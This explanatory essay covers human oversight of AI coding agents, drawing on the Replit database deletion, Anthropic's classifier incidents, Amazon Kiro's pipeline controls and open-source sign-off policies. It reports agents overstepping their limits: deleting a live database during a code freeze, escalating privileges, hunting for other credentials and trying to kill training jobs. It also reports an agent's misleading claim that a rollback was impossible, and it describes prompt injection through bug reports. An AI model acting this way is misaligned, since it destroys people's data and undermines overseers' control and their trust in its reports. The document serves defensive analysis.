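Most unattended runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest run in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The data predate auto mode and cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents that people start from a script and don't watch.

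New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data fit that conclusion, but as Anthropic notes, experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

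Even an experienced user who watches an agent can't always stop a harmful action in time. If she notices the agent building the wrong page, she can stop it and lose a few minutes, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though a single request can involve hundreds of actions.

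### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

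When asked what had happened, the agent generated an apology claiming it had "panicked" at empty query results. A model wrote that explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database, but he recovered the data and later said he should have challenged the claim. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and pointed out that the company had backups and a one-click restore.

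SaaStr's team had not realised that the preview and development versions of the app used the same database. The agent could therefore reach live data while it was only supposed to be building. Several limits might have helped, but whether some of them work depends on what the agent does.

| Limit | Would it have saved the data? |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to change anything | No, the agent had one |
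| A person approving each command | Only if she noticed the dangerous one |
| A classifier | Probably, but it misses some |
| A separate copy of the data for development | Yes, the agent would have deleted the copy |
| An account that can read live data but not change it | Yes, the database would have refused |
| Backups that somebody has practised restoring | Yes, except for changes since the last backup |

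The shop's programmers could set up a read-only account in two lines:

```sql
create role coding_agent login;
grant select on all tables in schema public to coding_agent;
```

If an agent using this account tries to delete the orders, a PostgreSQL database returns "permission denied for table orders", whatever the agent's reason. But this limit holds only if the agent can't find the password to an account with more permissions. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

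Replit took this route. Within days, Masad announced automatic separation of the development and live databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's documentation now says that the agent can read the live database through a copy but can't change it. The owner can still lose old data by publishing a new version of the app that discards it, and an agent that can read customers' records can leak them. Filling the development database with invented records avoids the leak, though it may not reveal faults that appear only with real data.

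Amazon's Kiro team applies the same principle to its whole pipeline. Inside IT reports that the team relies on limits instead of trusting the agent. The team decides in advance which files, programs, systems and credentials an agent may use, then lets the agent work. Anyone can file a bug report and hide instructions for an AI in it, so the agent that reads and labels the reports has no tools to carry out those instructions. Another process decides whether a coding agent should write a fix. The system records every action in a log that the agents can't alter.

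### Who answers for the code

Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine who is responsible for what it produces. Open-source projects have had to decide this quickly, because strangers can send them changes and volunteers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, closed the project's paid programme for security reports after six years because of worthless AI-generated reports. According to Michels and colleagues, he has also praised AI tools that found deep flaws when skilled people used them.

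The Linux kernel's developers require contributors to tag AI-assisted changes. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Contributors can therefore use agents, but a named person is responsible for each change.

The Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions, and Michels and colleagues believe it was the first open-source project to use Karpathy's term in a policy. Rust's rule covers how contributors work, whereas the kernel's rule covers who is responsible for the result. Both rules rely on contributors to be honest, because a diff doesn't show whether anybody read it and people can delete the traces that coding tools leave. A maintainer can still ask for an explanation of a change, and a contributor who can't give one has failed Willison's test for software development, regardless of the tag.

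Companies control the repository, so they can enforce sign-off rules, like the one Amazon denies having, more directly. By default, auto mode in Claude Code blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, from approving its own pull request, and from disabling automatic checks.

By default, however, the agent can push changes to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, according to Anthropic's documentation from November. Anthropic's earlier engineering post listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions to block. Code that reaches the main branch this way never becomes a pull request, so nobody has to approve it. A company that wants human sign-off has to turn on branch protection in the repository itself, which rejects such pushes whoever makes them.

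### Inside the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI face these questions at an unusual scale because their own models write much of their software, including the systems that train later models. A mistake in those systems can affect more than one product.

Anthropic uses auto mode as the default for all its internal Claude Code work. It has described three actions that the classifier stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes on about two thousand machine units and delete jobs that were using hundreds of processors for training. A third, asked for read-only access to billing data, tried to get full administrative control.

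Anthropic picked these examples to show that the classifier works, but it has also logged earlier incidents in which agents deleted branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

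Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Interventions may have fallen because the agents needed less help or because their users paid less attention, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described its controls on Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs in a sandbox, and users can't override the company's central settings. It can reach known websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A reviewer agent approves routine requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI also logs prompts, tool calls, approvals and blocked connections, because an ordinary security log shows that a file changed but not what the user had asked for. When an alert goes off, another AI agent reads the logs and passes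 its analysis to the security team. The post gives no figures for how often the controls stopped an agent or how often one got past them, so it isn't evidence that they work.

At both companies, models do much of the checking of other models, and people mainly see the exceptions. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a classifier from the same company as the agent may have similar blind spots. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way an error could spread. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, attack the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%.

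Several of the classifier's default rules forbid agents to weaken their own supervision. An agent may not rewrite its own session records, use Claude Code's interface to change its own permissions, or disable security tests. None of these rules requires a person to read the code. The two companies' accounts are almost entirely about what agents do, but an agent that stays within every limit can still write a faulty training program.

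In its February study, Anthropic argued against laws that would require people to approve every action, and for rules that focus on whether people can monitor agents and step in. Anthropic sells the agents, but its later experiment supports the first part of the argument, since testers who approved every step caught so little. Monitoring agents and stepping in is harder when they run while people sleep. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning. A programmer can reject a bad pull request the next day, but can't undo a deletion unless there is a backup.
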